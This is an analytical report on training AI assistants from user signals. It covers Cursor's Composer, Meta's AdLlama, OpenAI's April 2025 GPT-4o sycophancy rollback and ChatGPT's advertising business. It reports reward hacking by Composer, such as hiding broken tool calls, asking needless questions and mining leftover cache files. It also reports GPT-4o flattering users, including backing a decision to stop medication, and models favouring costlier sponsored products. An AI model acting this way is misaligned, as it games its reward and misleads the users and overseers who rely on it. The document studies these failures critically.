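### Whether working users expose the tricks

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward calculation can have a flaw. But it argues that cheating is also harder to hide from live users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

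This argument has some merit. A programmer whose agent keeps issuing broken commands gets nothing done and will probably say so. But the company's two examples don't support the argument very well. Because Cursor discarded the broken calls, a user's annoyance at one couldn't lower the model's reward. And Jackson and colleagues say they caught the needless questions through monitoring. Users may well have been irritated, but that didn't stop the training from making the problem worse.

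Monitoring can also catch cheating when there are no users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, where staff noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. They added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from working projects. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor discovered these tricks with monitoring agents.

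The company's argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want. In that case, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But reward hacking happens only when the reward fails to capture what users want, so the argument rules out the problem by assumption.

One reason the reward may miss what users want is that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while bad code can take months to cause trouble. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. He, Miller and colleagues estimate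 that these problems then slowed the projects down.

All of these projects had adopted Cursor by March 2025, before Composer's live training, and their developers could choose models from several companies. The study therefore can't show that training on user reactions made the code worse. But it shows that developers can accept code whose problems appear long after a five-hour training cycle ends. An edit may persist because it is good or because nobody looked at it closely.

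Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to improve as agents take on longer jobs. Users will return every few hours to judge a finished result instead of a single edit, so they will react less often, but each reaction will be more informative. That should help with faults users can see in the finished work, but not with those that appear later.

### How a better model can lose an A/B test

A live test can favour the wrong model even if users judge every answer correctly, because people change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two models and 100 users for each. Everyone begins by asking for a routine work email, and both models write a usable draft 90% of the time. The old model's drafts are mostly bland and only 10 are excellent, while the new model writes 80 excellent drafts.

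People who get an excellent draft trust the model with a difficult email next. Those who get a bland draft ask for another routine email, and those who get an unusable draft leave. On difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new model 70%.

In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones and succeeds on 83.3% of them. The new model receives 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones and succeeds on 72.2%. The new model loses the A/B test even though it is just as good at routine requests and far better at difficult ones.

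Li splits such a result into the effect of the model and the effect of the requests it receives. If both models had received the old model's mix of requests in the second round, the new one would have succeeded 87.8% of the time, 4.4 points more than the old one. But the new model received a harder mix, which lowered its success rate by 15.6 points and left it 11.1 points behind.

The same arithmetic lets a model raise its score by steering people towards easy requests, even if no single reply is bad. Users of a coding agent that handled small fixes well and large features poorly might learn to ask only for small fixes, and a higher share of the agent's edits would then persist. This learned influence would be closer to Russell's account than a misplaced goodbye is, because the system would gain from changing what its users do next.

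There is no sign that this has happened at Cursor. Cursor reports that the number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled after the first week of January 2026, and that the median pull request, a set of changes submitted for review, more than doubled in size. People seem to be giving the agents bigger jobs. But these figures cover the whole product, and the same growth gives each reviewer more code to check. To rule out steering in an A/B test, a company would need to follow Li's advice and report the mix of requests and the success rate for each kind.

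### Advertisements written for clicks

People have long written the text of Facebook ads, while a system decides who sees them. Meta has now used clicks on the ads to train a model that writes the text too. This removes a limit of ordinary feeds, where the system that ranks the content doesn't create it.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on text an advertiser enters. The advertiser can edit the suggestions and pick up to five versions to run. Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

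The training data came from advertisers who had run several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Since only the text differed, the researchers could train a reward model on pairs of texts, treating the one with the higher click rate as preferred. AdLlama tended to write advertisements that were too long when trained against this reward model, so they had to add a length penalty.

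Thousands of people had clicked on or scrolled past each text in AdLlama's training data. Recommenders use the same kind of implicit feedback, but here it changed the weights of a model that writes text. Because no single viewer's taste mattered much, AdLlama could learn what works on an audience but not on a particular gullible person.

In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had learned only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of advertisements, which suggests they liked its suggestions. Some of the extra clicks may have come from these additional variations, which gave the delivery system more texts to choose from.

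That gain is modest next to Chai's, but AdLlama was trained only once, on old data, and was compared with a model that already wrote decent advertisements. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into training, so that later versions could try new styles and learn from how users respond.

The test tracked clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so we don't know whether AdLlama's text was as accurate as the imitation model's. Small models that El and Zou trained to win over simulated customers sometimes invented product features. AdLlama has a safeguard that those models lacked, since an advertiser must approve each text and could get into trouble for a false claim. But the advertiser also gains from clicks, and a viewer who clicks on a misleading promise finds out only after the click has counted in the text's favour.

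Clicks are also an imperfect measure of what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. An advertiser who pays for clicks that don't lead to sales has a reason to stop using the ad text. This check protects the advertiser's budget, but it helps viewers only to the extent that disappointed viewers don't buy.

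### Why companion chat and coding differ

What users can check better explains why training went wrong in different ways for companion chatbots and coding agents than the ability to generate text, which both have. A user can see whether code runs or crashes, however charming the agent was, but a companion's reply affects the user's mood, and the reaction the company records is part of that effect.

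The models' learned habits fit this explanation. Meta's assistant became warmer and said goodbye more, which raised its score by appealing to users' feelings, or at least to their habits of politeness. Programmers could test Composer's code, and the model learned tricks that kept failed work from being scored at all. It did not persuade a programmer that bad code was good in either of Cursor's examples.

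The right number of clarifying questions depended on what the user needed, which neither reward measured. The heart-trained assistant asked fewer questions because people seldom gave them hearts. Composer asked too many because a question carried no risk of a rejected edit.

Cursor's examples may also give too favourable an impression of coding. A sudden fall in edits is easy to see on a chart, but if Composer had learned to describe weak code so confidently that users stopped reviewing it, more edits would have persisted, fewer people would have complained, and both metrics would have improved. Being able to check the code protects users only if they do so before the reward arrives, and He and colleagues' results make it plausible that such code could survive for months.

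In companion chat, it is unclear even what a check should look for. Someone who talks to a fictional character for an extra hour may have enjoyed the evening or may have been putting off sleep. Asking them at the end of the chat wouldn't settle which, because people tend to rate agreement highly even when it serves them badly. Chai's retry button is probably the most trustworthy of the companion signals, because it records a plain failure to give the user what they wanted. Using it also improved retention more than predicting whether people would keep talking did.

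General assistants do both kinds of work with the same weights, sometimes in the same conversation. If a developer pools everyone's reactions for training, the reactions of people seeking comfort will influence how the assistant answers people seeking facts. As a partial remedy, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a predicted heart reaction only if the reply also scores highly for helpfulness. A warm tone could then no longer make up for a worse answer, although this depends on how accurately the score measures helpfulness.

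| System | Signal | Horizon of the reward | Gain in live tests | Known side effects | What the person reacting can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's companion chatbots | Implicit: the user keeps talking or doesn't retry | The next message or two | Up to 30.3% more users active on day 30 | None reported; wellbeing not measured | Little beyond their own enjoyment |
| Meta's general assistant | Explicit: hearts | One reply | 9.7% or 28% more hearts | Lower helpfulness, more safety violations, needless goodbyes | Facts and practical advice, but rarely emotional support |
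| Cursor's Composer | Implicit: edits persist, few complaints | Usually within an hour | 2.28% more edits persist, 3.13% fewer complaints | Broken tool calls and needless questions, both since corrected | Whether the code works now, but not what it will cost later |
| Meta's AdLlama | Implicit: clicks | One viewing of an advertisement | 6.7% higher click rate | Overlong text, which a penalty corrected; accuracy not measured | Almost nothing until after the click |

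## A case report on the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as Meta trained an assistant on heart reactions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Reporters later interviewed employees, whose recollections differ from those accounts in several places.

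### What changed in training

OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments to training separately and then combined them in a single model. According to OpenAI's fuller account, published on May 2, the April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't disclose what this signal measured or how much weight it had.

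An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points higher than a frank one on user feedback and 1 point lower on the primary signal. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, flattery changes the total reward by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

The flattering reply therefore scores higher only when w, the weight of feedback, is above one third. At w = 0.25, it scores 0.25 points lower. Raising w to 0.30 narrows the gap to 0.10, so the change looks safe. A second increase of the same size brings w to 0.35, and the flattering reply now scores 0.05 points higher. Training then makes flattering replies more common, although neither increase would have done so alone.

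Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) later tested models with two weeks of context from 38 users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, but the result makes OpenAI's suspicion more plausible.

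### From good test results to a rollback

The update did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations and with the few users in the A/B test, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The company chose to rely on the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

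OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described subtle changes that made the model "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. Users soon posted examples of the updated model's responses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several, including praise for a plan to sell excrement on a stick and support for a user's decision to stop taking medication.

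By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see problems in the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problems. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the older version first and paying users got it later on April 29.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testers more say and add a trial phase for volunteers. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In that account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities.

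### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful for A/B testing. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

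In early 2023, OpenAI started tracking figures such as the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled the tracking as controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of returning users had become an important measure of success.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did very well with users, and one person who had worked on the model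 described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Engineers therefore kept using the preference signals in later updates, although some colleagues warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

| Point | OpenAI in April and May 2025 | Later press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' concerns | Some disliked the tone, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for tone objected to over-the-top validation and opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |
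| A/B results | Users seemed to like the update | Users also came back to it daily more often |
| Cause | Several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
| History of preference signals | The update added a signal from thumbs ratings | Users' choices between paired replies had already shaped GPT-4o |
| Version restored | More balanced | Also sycophantic |

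The disagreement about testers is the most serious. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about the fault and launched anyway, which is harder to excuse than overlooking vague unease. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a test result.

The explanations of the cause are easier to reconcile, because giving more weight to user feedback is one way to weaken the other signals. Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That would help explain why changing the instructions on Sunday night reduced the flattery so quickly.

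The reported return rate raises a problem for OpenAI's own remedy of looking at longer-term outcomes. Whether users return each day is already a longer-term outcome than a thumbs-up on one reply, and HH did better on both. A company that replaced ratings with return visits could therefore have chosen the same version. To reject HH, OpenAI would have needed a measure on which flattery scores poorly, such as whether users still thought months later that the advice had been good.

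### Learned flattery and the choice to release it

Two kinds of emergent optimization, learned influence and company-level optimization, seem to have worked together. Training on ratings taught the model to flatter, and the company then chose HH, the candidate that did best with users. Choosing among a handful of versions provides only two or three bits of selection, which can explain why HH reached the public but not how the flattery arose.

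An earlier GPT-4o update, from August 2024, is a purer case of company-level optimization. OpenAI released it because experiments and qualitative feedback showed that users tended to prefer it. In the release notes, OpenAI admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the new responses differed.

Nothing in the record suggests that the model was planning how to raise a score. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. We would expect a system that was working out how to win approval to notice the joke, or at least to avoid praise so indiscriminate that people shared it to mock it. A habit of praising whatever the user suggests explains the reply better.

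The ratings behind that habit were explicit feedback, but this did not prevent the failure. Like the participants in the experiments on flattering advice, users may have thought they were rewarding quality.

OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could therefore use ratings more narrowly, treating complaints as reports of possible faults to be checked by other means, without training the model to seek praise. Some users would still complain about answers that were true but unwelcome.

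The restraint came from the other reward signals. This is an advantage over a typical feed, where even the penalties on a post depend on predictions that users will block or report it. But OpenAI upset the balance between the signals unintentionally, so they offer little protection unless the developer also tests the resulting model for the fault they are meant to restrain.

### How quickly users can notice

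Users exposed in a weekend the flattery that the A/B test had missed. One likely reason is that people in the test saw only their own conversations, while users could compare theirs after the release. A person told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it, but they have less reason to once thousands of others report being told the same about their own plans.

A feed's users would have more trouble doing this. GPT-4o's flattery was visible in the text of its replies, but a screenshot of one post doesn't reveal a bias in how a feed selects posts. Outsiders needed browser extensions and thousands of participants to measure such a bias on X.

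But the people who complained may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. The A/B results suggest that many others may have enjoyed the new version until the company removed it.

Even when people can read a fault in a model's output, they also may not find its cause quickly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later, less serious case. From November 2025, staff noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often, but they found the source only after launching GPT-5.4 the following March. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, they had used a reward signal that happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

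The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions, probably partly because the model was later trained on its own outputs. By the time OpenAI understood this, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too. OpenAI had promised selectable personalities as one remedy for sycophancy, but the Nerdy personality introduced a new reward with its own side effect. Tracing that side effect took months, even though it was an odd word that anyone could search for.

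### The sycophancy that stayed

On a less reassuring reading of the rollback, users may have caught HH because it flattered clumsily, while a version that flattered more skillfully stayed in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide strong evidence for this reading. The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the failure that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, but OpenAI kept it because going further back would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

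Because HH's failure was so visible, the company withdrew it after less than a week. But it went back to GG, which also flattered users, though less, and drew fewer complaints. GG remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than three months after the company had acknowledged the milder fault.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases show why the flattery worried people, but not how many crises GG caused or whether HH was worse. Reporters had no comparable count for a less sycophantic model, and some of the troubling conversations began before GG's release.

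The case shows that deliberate ratings can help push a widely used assistant towards flattery and that a major developer's tests can miss it, but not how often this happens. The public learned about HH because its flattery was so obvious, and a company could release a subtler version without causing a scandal. The case also can't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once. To measure that effect, the company would have to train two models that differ only in whether they use the signal, and publish the comparison.

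### User signals after the rollback

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users wanted the old model back. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of chatbots, recounts users' complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten the rapport they had built with GPT-4o. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users and in October promised a version that behaved more like it. That month, Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Among other goals, the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

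In his "code red" memo of December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, adds that Altman wanted to lead LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two replies. Trying to top that ranking would mean catering to much the same preference for pleasing answers that had helped cause the trouble in April.

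OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low, because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users the previous autumn.

User preferences continued to shape the product. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of one of its models because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes a March update that drew directly on user feedback about tone, relevance and conversational flow. Thirteen days later, the company released another update to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies. Some users had called these endings engagement-driven, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s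 Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*. One would expect such teasers from a model rewarded for continued conversation, but they could also have come from imitating human clickbait, and OpenAI's release note did not explain their origin.

OpenAI also continued to work on sycophancy. An announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* listed reduced sycophancy among the improvements in a May 2026 update. In August, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, where agreeing with the user harms accuracy most.

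## Business records on advertising, subscriptions and paid usage

ChatGPT carried no advertisements when it flattered its users in April 2025, so advertising can't have caused that failure. But people who doubt that assistants will turn out like feeds often cite how companies make money from them, by selling users' attention in the case of feeds and by charging for the work in the case of assistants. How much that difference matters depends on what each kind of revenue rewards and on how many assistants still carry no ads.

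### What each source of revenue rewards

Depending on the contract, advertisers pay when an ad appears, when someone clicks on it or when someone buys. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however many questions the subscriber asks, so the company gains from renewals. With usage pricing, which is common when businesses build on a developer's models, the customer pays for the amount of text the model processes, so the developer gains from heavier use.

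A platform spends very little to show one more existing post, while an assistant has to compute every reply. In this example, a reply costs $0.005 in computing power. On a free plan, one reply in five carries an ad, 1% of ads get a click, and the advertiser pays $4 per click. Each reply earns an average of 0.2 × 0.01 × $4 = $0.008, for a profit of $0.003. A second plan costs $20 a month, and a third charges $0.01 per reply. The table shows the monthly profit from one user on each plan.

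| Replies per month | Free plan with ads | $20 subscription | Usage pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.60 | $19 | $1 |
| 2,000 | $6 | $10 | $10 |
| 6,000 | $18 | −$10 | $30 |

These numbers are invented, although the $4 is within the $3 to $5 per click that OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends as a starting maximum bid. The subscriber becomes unprofitable above 4,000 replies a month. An ad-funded feed has no such limit, because its most active users are usually its most valuable.

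The most profitable subscriber pays every month and hardly asks anything, but people who hardly use a product tend to cancel it. Suppose a subscriber who gets 2,000 replies a month brings in $10 of monthly profit and has a 10% chance of cancelling each month. Such subscribers stay for ten months on average, for a total profit of $100 each. Suppose a more engaging assistant then halves the chance of cancelling but leads each subscriber to ask for 500 more replies a month. Monthly profit falls to $7.50, but the average stay rises to twenty months and total profit to $150. Total profit stays above the original $100 until use reaches 3,000 replies a month. A company that charges a flat fee can therefore gain from increasing engagement, because it leads subscribers to renew, but only up to a limit that a feed doesn't have.

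Free plans can lose money as well. If one reply in ten carries an ad, a reply earns $0.004 on average and costs $0.005. The company would then lose more if people chatted more, but would gain if they talked more about things to buy. The cost of replies therefore gives the company less reason to keep people chatting and more reason to bring up shopping.

Companies can also change the plans. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of pricing for language model platforms, treats the number of ads, the usage limits and the subscription price as linked choices. Relaxing the limits on a free plan, for instance, gives people less reason to pay. The paper also notes that the price of running models at a given level of performance has fallen sharply. If a reply in the example cost a tenth as much, the subscriber would stay profitable up to 40,000 replies a month, and the free plan would make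 money even with an ad on one reply in ten. Lower computing costs make an assistant's economics more like a feed's, unless developers spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

Usage pricing has a different weakness, because a developer could earn twice as much when its agent takes forty steps on a job that needs twenty. But the customer can compare the bill with the work, and a business that pays thousands of dollars a month has good reason to. The developer also gains little if the agent changes the customer's mood or opinions.

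### ChatGPT's advertising business

OpenAI announced its plans for ads on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The ads would appear for adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the US. More expensive subscriptions would have no ads. Testing began in the US on February 9.

By August 31, ChatGPT's advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on November 30. These rates project a short recent period over a full year, so a burst of holiday shopping can inflate them. The number of advertisers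 passed 100,000 in October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that its product reaches 1.2 billion people a week. At the holiday rate of $3 billion a year, ads would earn $2.50 per person. One Go subscriber pays $96 a year, about as much as ads would earn from 38 average users. OpenAI projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, and the holiday rate would be about 9% of that. The company still earns most of its money from subscriptions, business contracts and usage fees, but it now also has an advertising business, whose income depends on what a very large number of non-paying users do.

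Most of those users' requests are unrelated to work. The share in September 2026 was about three-quarters on the free plan and 57.6% on Go, according to OpenAI data reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Practical guidance was the largest topic across consumer plans. Ads therefore pay for many of the conversations in which users have the most trouble telling good advice from pleasing advice.

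### How ChatGPT selects an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ads are chosen. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for ads with similar lists, much as LinkedIn finds candidate posts. A language model also interprets the chat and nominates candidates. Filters check each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement, apply the advertiser's budget and remove duplicates. An auction then sets the placement and price. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction from another model.

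The help page calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would match the runner-up's score. Suppose advertiser A bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and advertiser B bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.4, so B wins and pays 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 per click. An advertiser with low relevance can still win, but has to pay much more per click.

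ChatGPT contains an ordinary recommender for ads alongside its assistant. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads among the signals used to select ads at launch.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it will always offer a paid plan without ads. The services, models and code that handle ads are separate from those that write replies, which makes it hard for an advertiser's bid to alter the answer above its ad.

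### Pressures that remain

Even if ads run on separate code, advertising revenue can still influence which version of the assistant the company launches. Suppose the company is choosing between two versions, neither of which has ever processed an ad. When a user asks about a hiking trail, version 1 describes the trail, while version 2 also offers to compare boots. If 8% of version 1's conversations attract an ad and 10% of version 2's do, version 2 brings in 25% more advertising revenue. A manager who sees that figure before the launch has a reason to pick version 2. If the manager picks it for that reason, advertising will have shaped the answers through company-level optimization. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness would rule this out if it covers launch decisions as well as training, but outsiders can't see which figures the company consults.

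A company can also keep the promise about time spent while trying to increase the number of people who return each day, as OpenAI was doing in late 2025. Each of those visits can now bring in advertising revenue. On the free plan, OpenAI lets people decline ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

For now, more conversations might not bring OpenAI much more money. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two advertising technology companies to sell unused ad space. While it has unsold space, OpenAI gains more from finding advertisers, or from conversations that advertisers want to appear beside, than from longer chats regardless of topic.

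That could change as ad targeting improves. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that a chatbot can fall back on data about people's behaviour elsewhere when a conversation has no commercial topic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) lists custom audiences among the platform's new features. If ads sell well beside any conversation, the company has less reason to steer people towards shopping and more reason to keep them chatting, just as a company that runs a feed has reason to keep people scrolling.

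Advertisers have also moved from paying for attention towards paying for purchases. At first they paid per view. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click, along with tools for measuring the purchases and sign-ups that follow (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, most campaigns used bids based on clicks or outcomes. OpenAI argues that this ties the system to real results, and it does remove some of the reward for keeping people idly scrolling. But a purchase is poor evidence that the product suited the buyer. Counting later purchases also lengthens the ad recommender's time horizon, so it could be rewarded for showing an ad that gets few clicks today but makes people want something they will buy next week.

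People in distress may be unusually easy to sell to. OpenAI's *Ad policies* define "personal vulnerability" to include grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship, and the company says it designs its safeguards to keep ads out of sensitive contexts. From the start, it also excluded ads from conversations about health, mental health and politics. These rules work only when the system recognizes the context. If it fails to recognize that a user is lonely, and that user buys readily, a recommender trained on purchases will learn from the sale.

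OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. These results suggest that the ads visibly annoyed few people, but the figures are the company's own and cover less than two months of testing in one country. Trust would also stay high if ads or answers influenced people without their noticing.

### When the model works for the advertiser

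The separation between ads and answers may narrow. In January, OpenAI suggested that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly before buying, and in August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Answering questions in an ad would require a model to write on the advertiser's behalf.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can sell. In the study, 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book from a real catalogue using either a search page or a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

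| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

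Replacing search with a chatbot that only placed the sponsored books first made no significant difference to how often people chose them. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The wording therefore influenced people far more than the position did, which supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answers. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion, which suggests that labels would offer little protection if OpenAI reversed that decision.

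The harm to these participants was probably small. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept the book regardless of how they had chosen it, a result that *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) highlights in its review of the experiment. But some participants valued their book less after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

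*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond when a sponsored product is plainly worse for the user. In one test, a model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and its instructions only gently favoured the sponsor. According to a summary by Goodie, a marketing company, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

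The spread suggests that a developer's training strongly affects how far a model will go for a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that users could remove the preference for sponsored options in all of them by asking for a comparison, in a request of about thirty tokens. Comparing offers gives no protection when the sponsored product is itself harmful. Users also have to suspect a problem before they ask for a comparison, and in Salvi's experiment fewer than one in four people who used a persuasive chatbot without a warning noticed any bias.

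An assistant can also influence a purchase through its questions. If it asks someone shopping for a laptop about screen quality but never about price, it can lead them to an expensive model without praising any product. For this reason, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* argues for studying the questions as well as the answers. A check only for sponsored products in the text would miss this kind of influence.

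In these experiments, the researchers told the models to favour the sponsor. The results show what an assistant can do for an advertiser when instructed to, but not that a model would learn to favour sponsors from advertising revenue. OpenAI's published design gives the assistant no such instructions.

### Companies that refuse ads

A few days before OpenAI began its test, Anthropic announced that its assistant would carry no ads. *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements the user did not ask for. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, environment and habits, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

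Anthropic also argues that even ads in a separate box reward a company for how much time people spend and how often they return, whereas the most useful conversation might be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. ChatGPT's advertising business grew from a small test to 100,000 advertisers in eight months, though the ads have stayed outside the answers.

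Sam Altman replied the same week. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would never run the kind of ads Anthropic had mocked in its commercials, and that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people". On this view, ads fund access for people who would otherwise have a worse assistant or none. *Monetizing Intelligence* partly supports this view. In its model, adding ads to a subscription service can make some people on the fully ad-funded plan better off, while people on the partly ad-funded and ad-free plans end up worse off.

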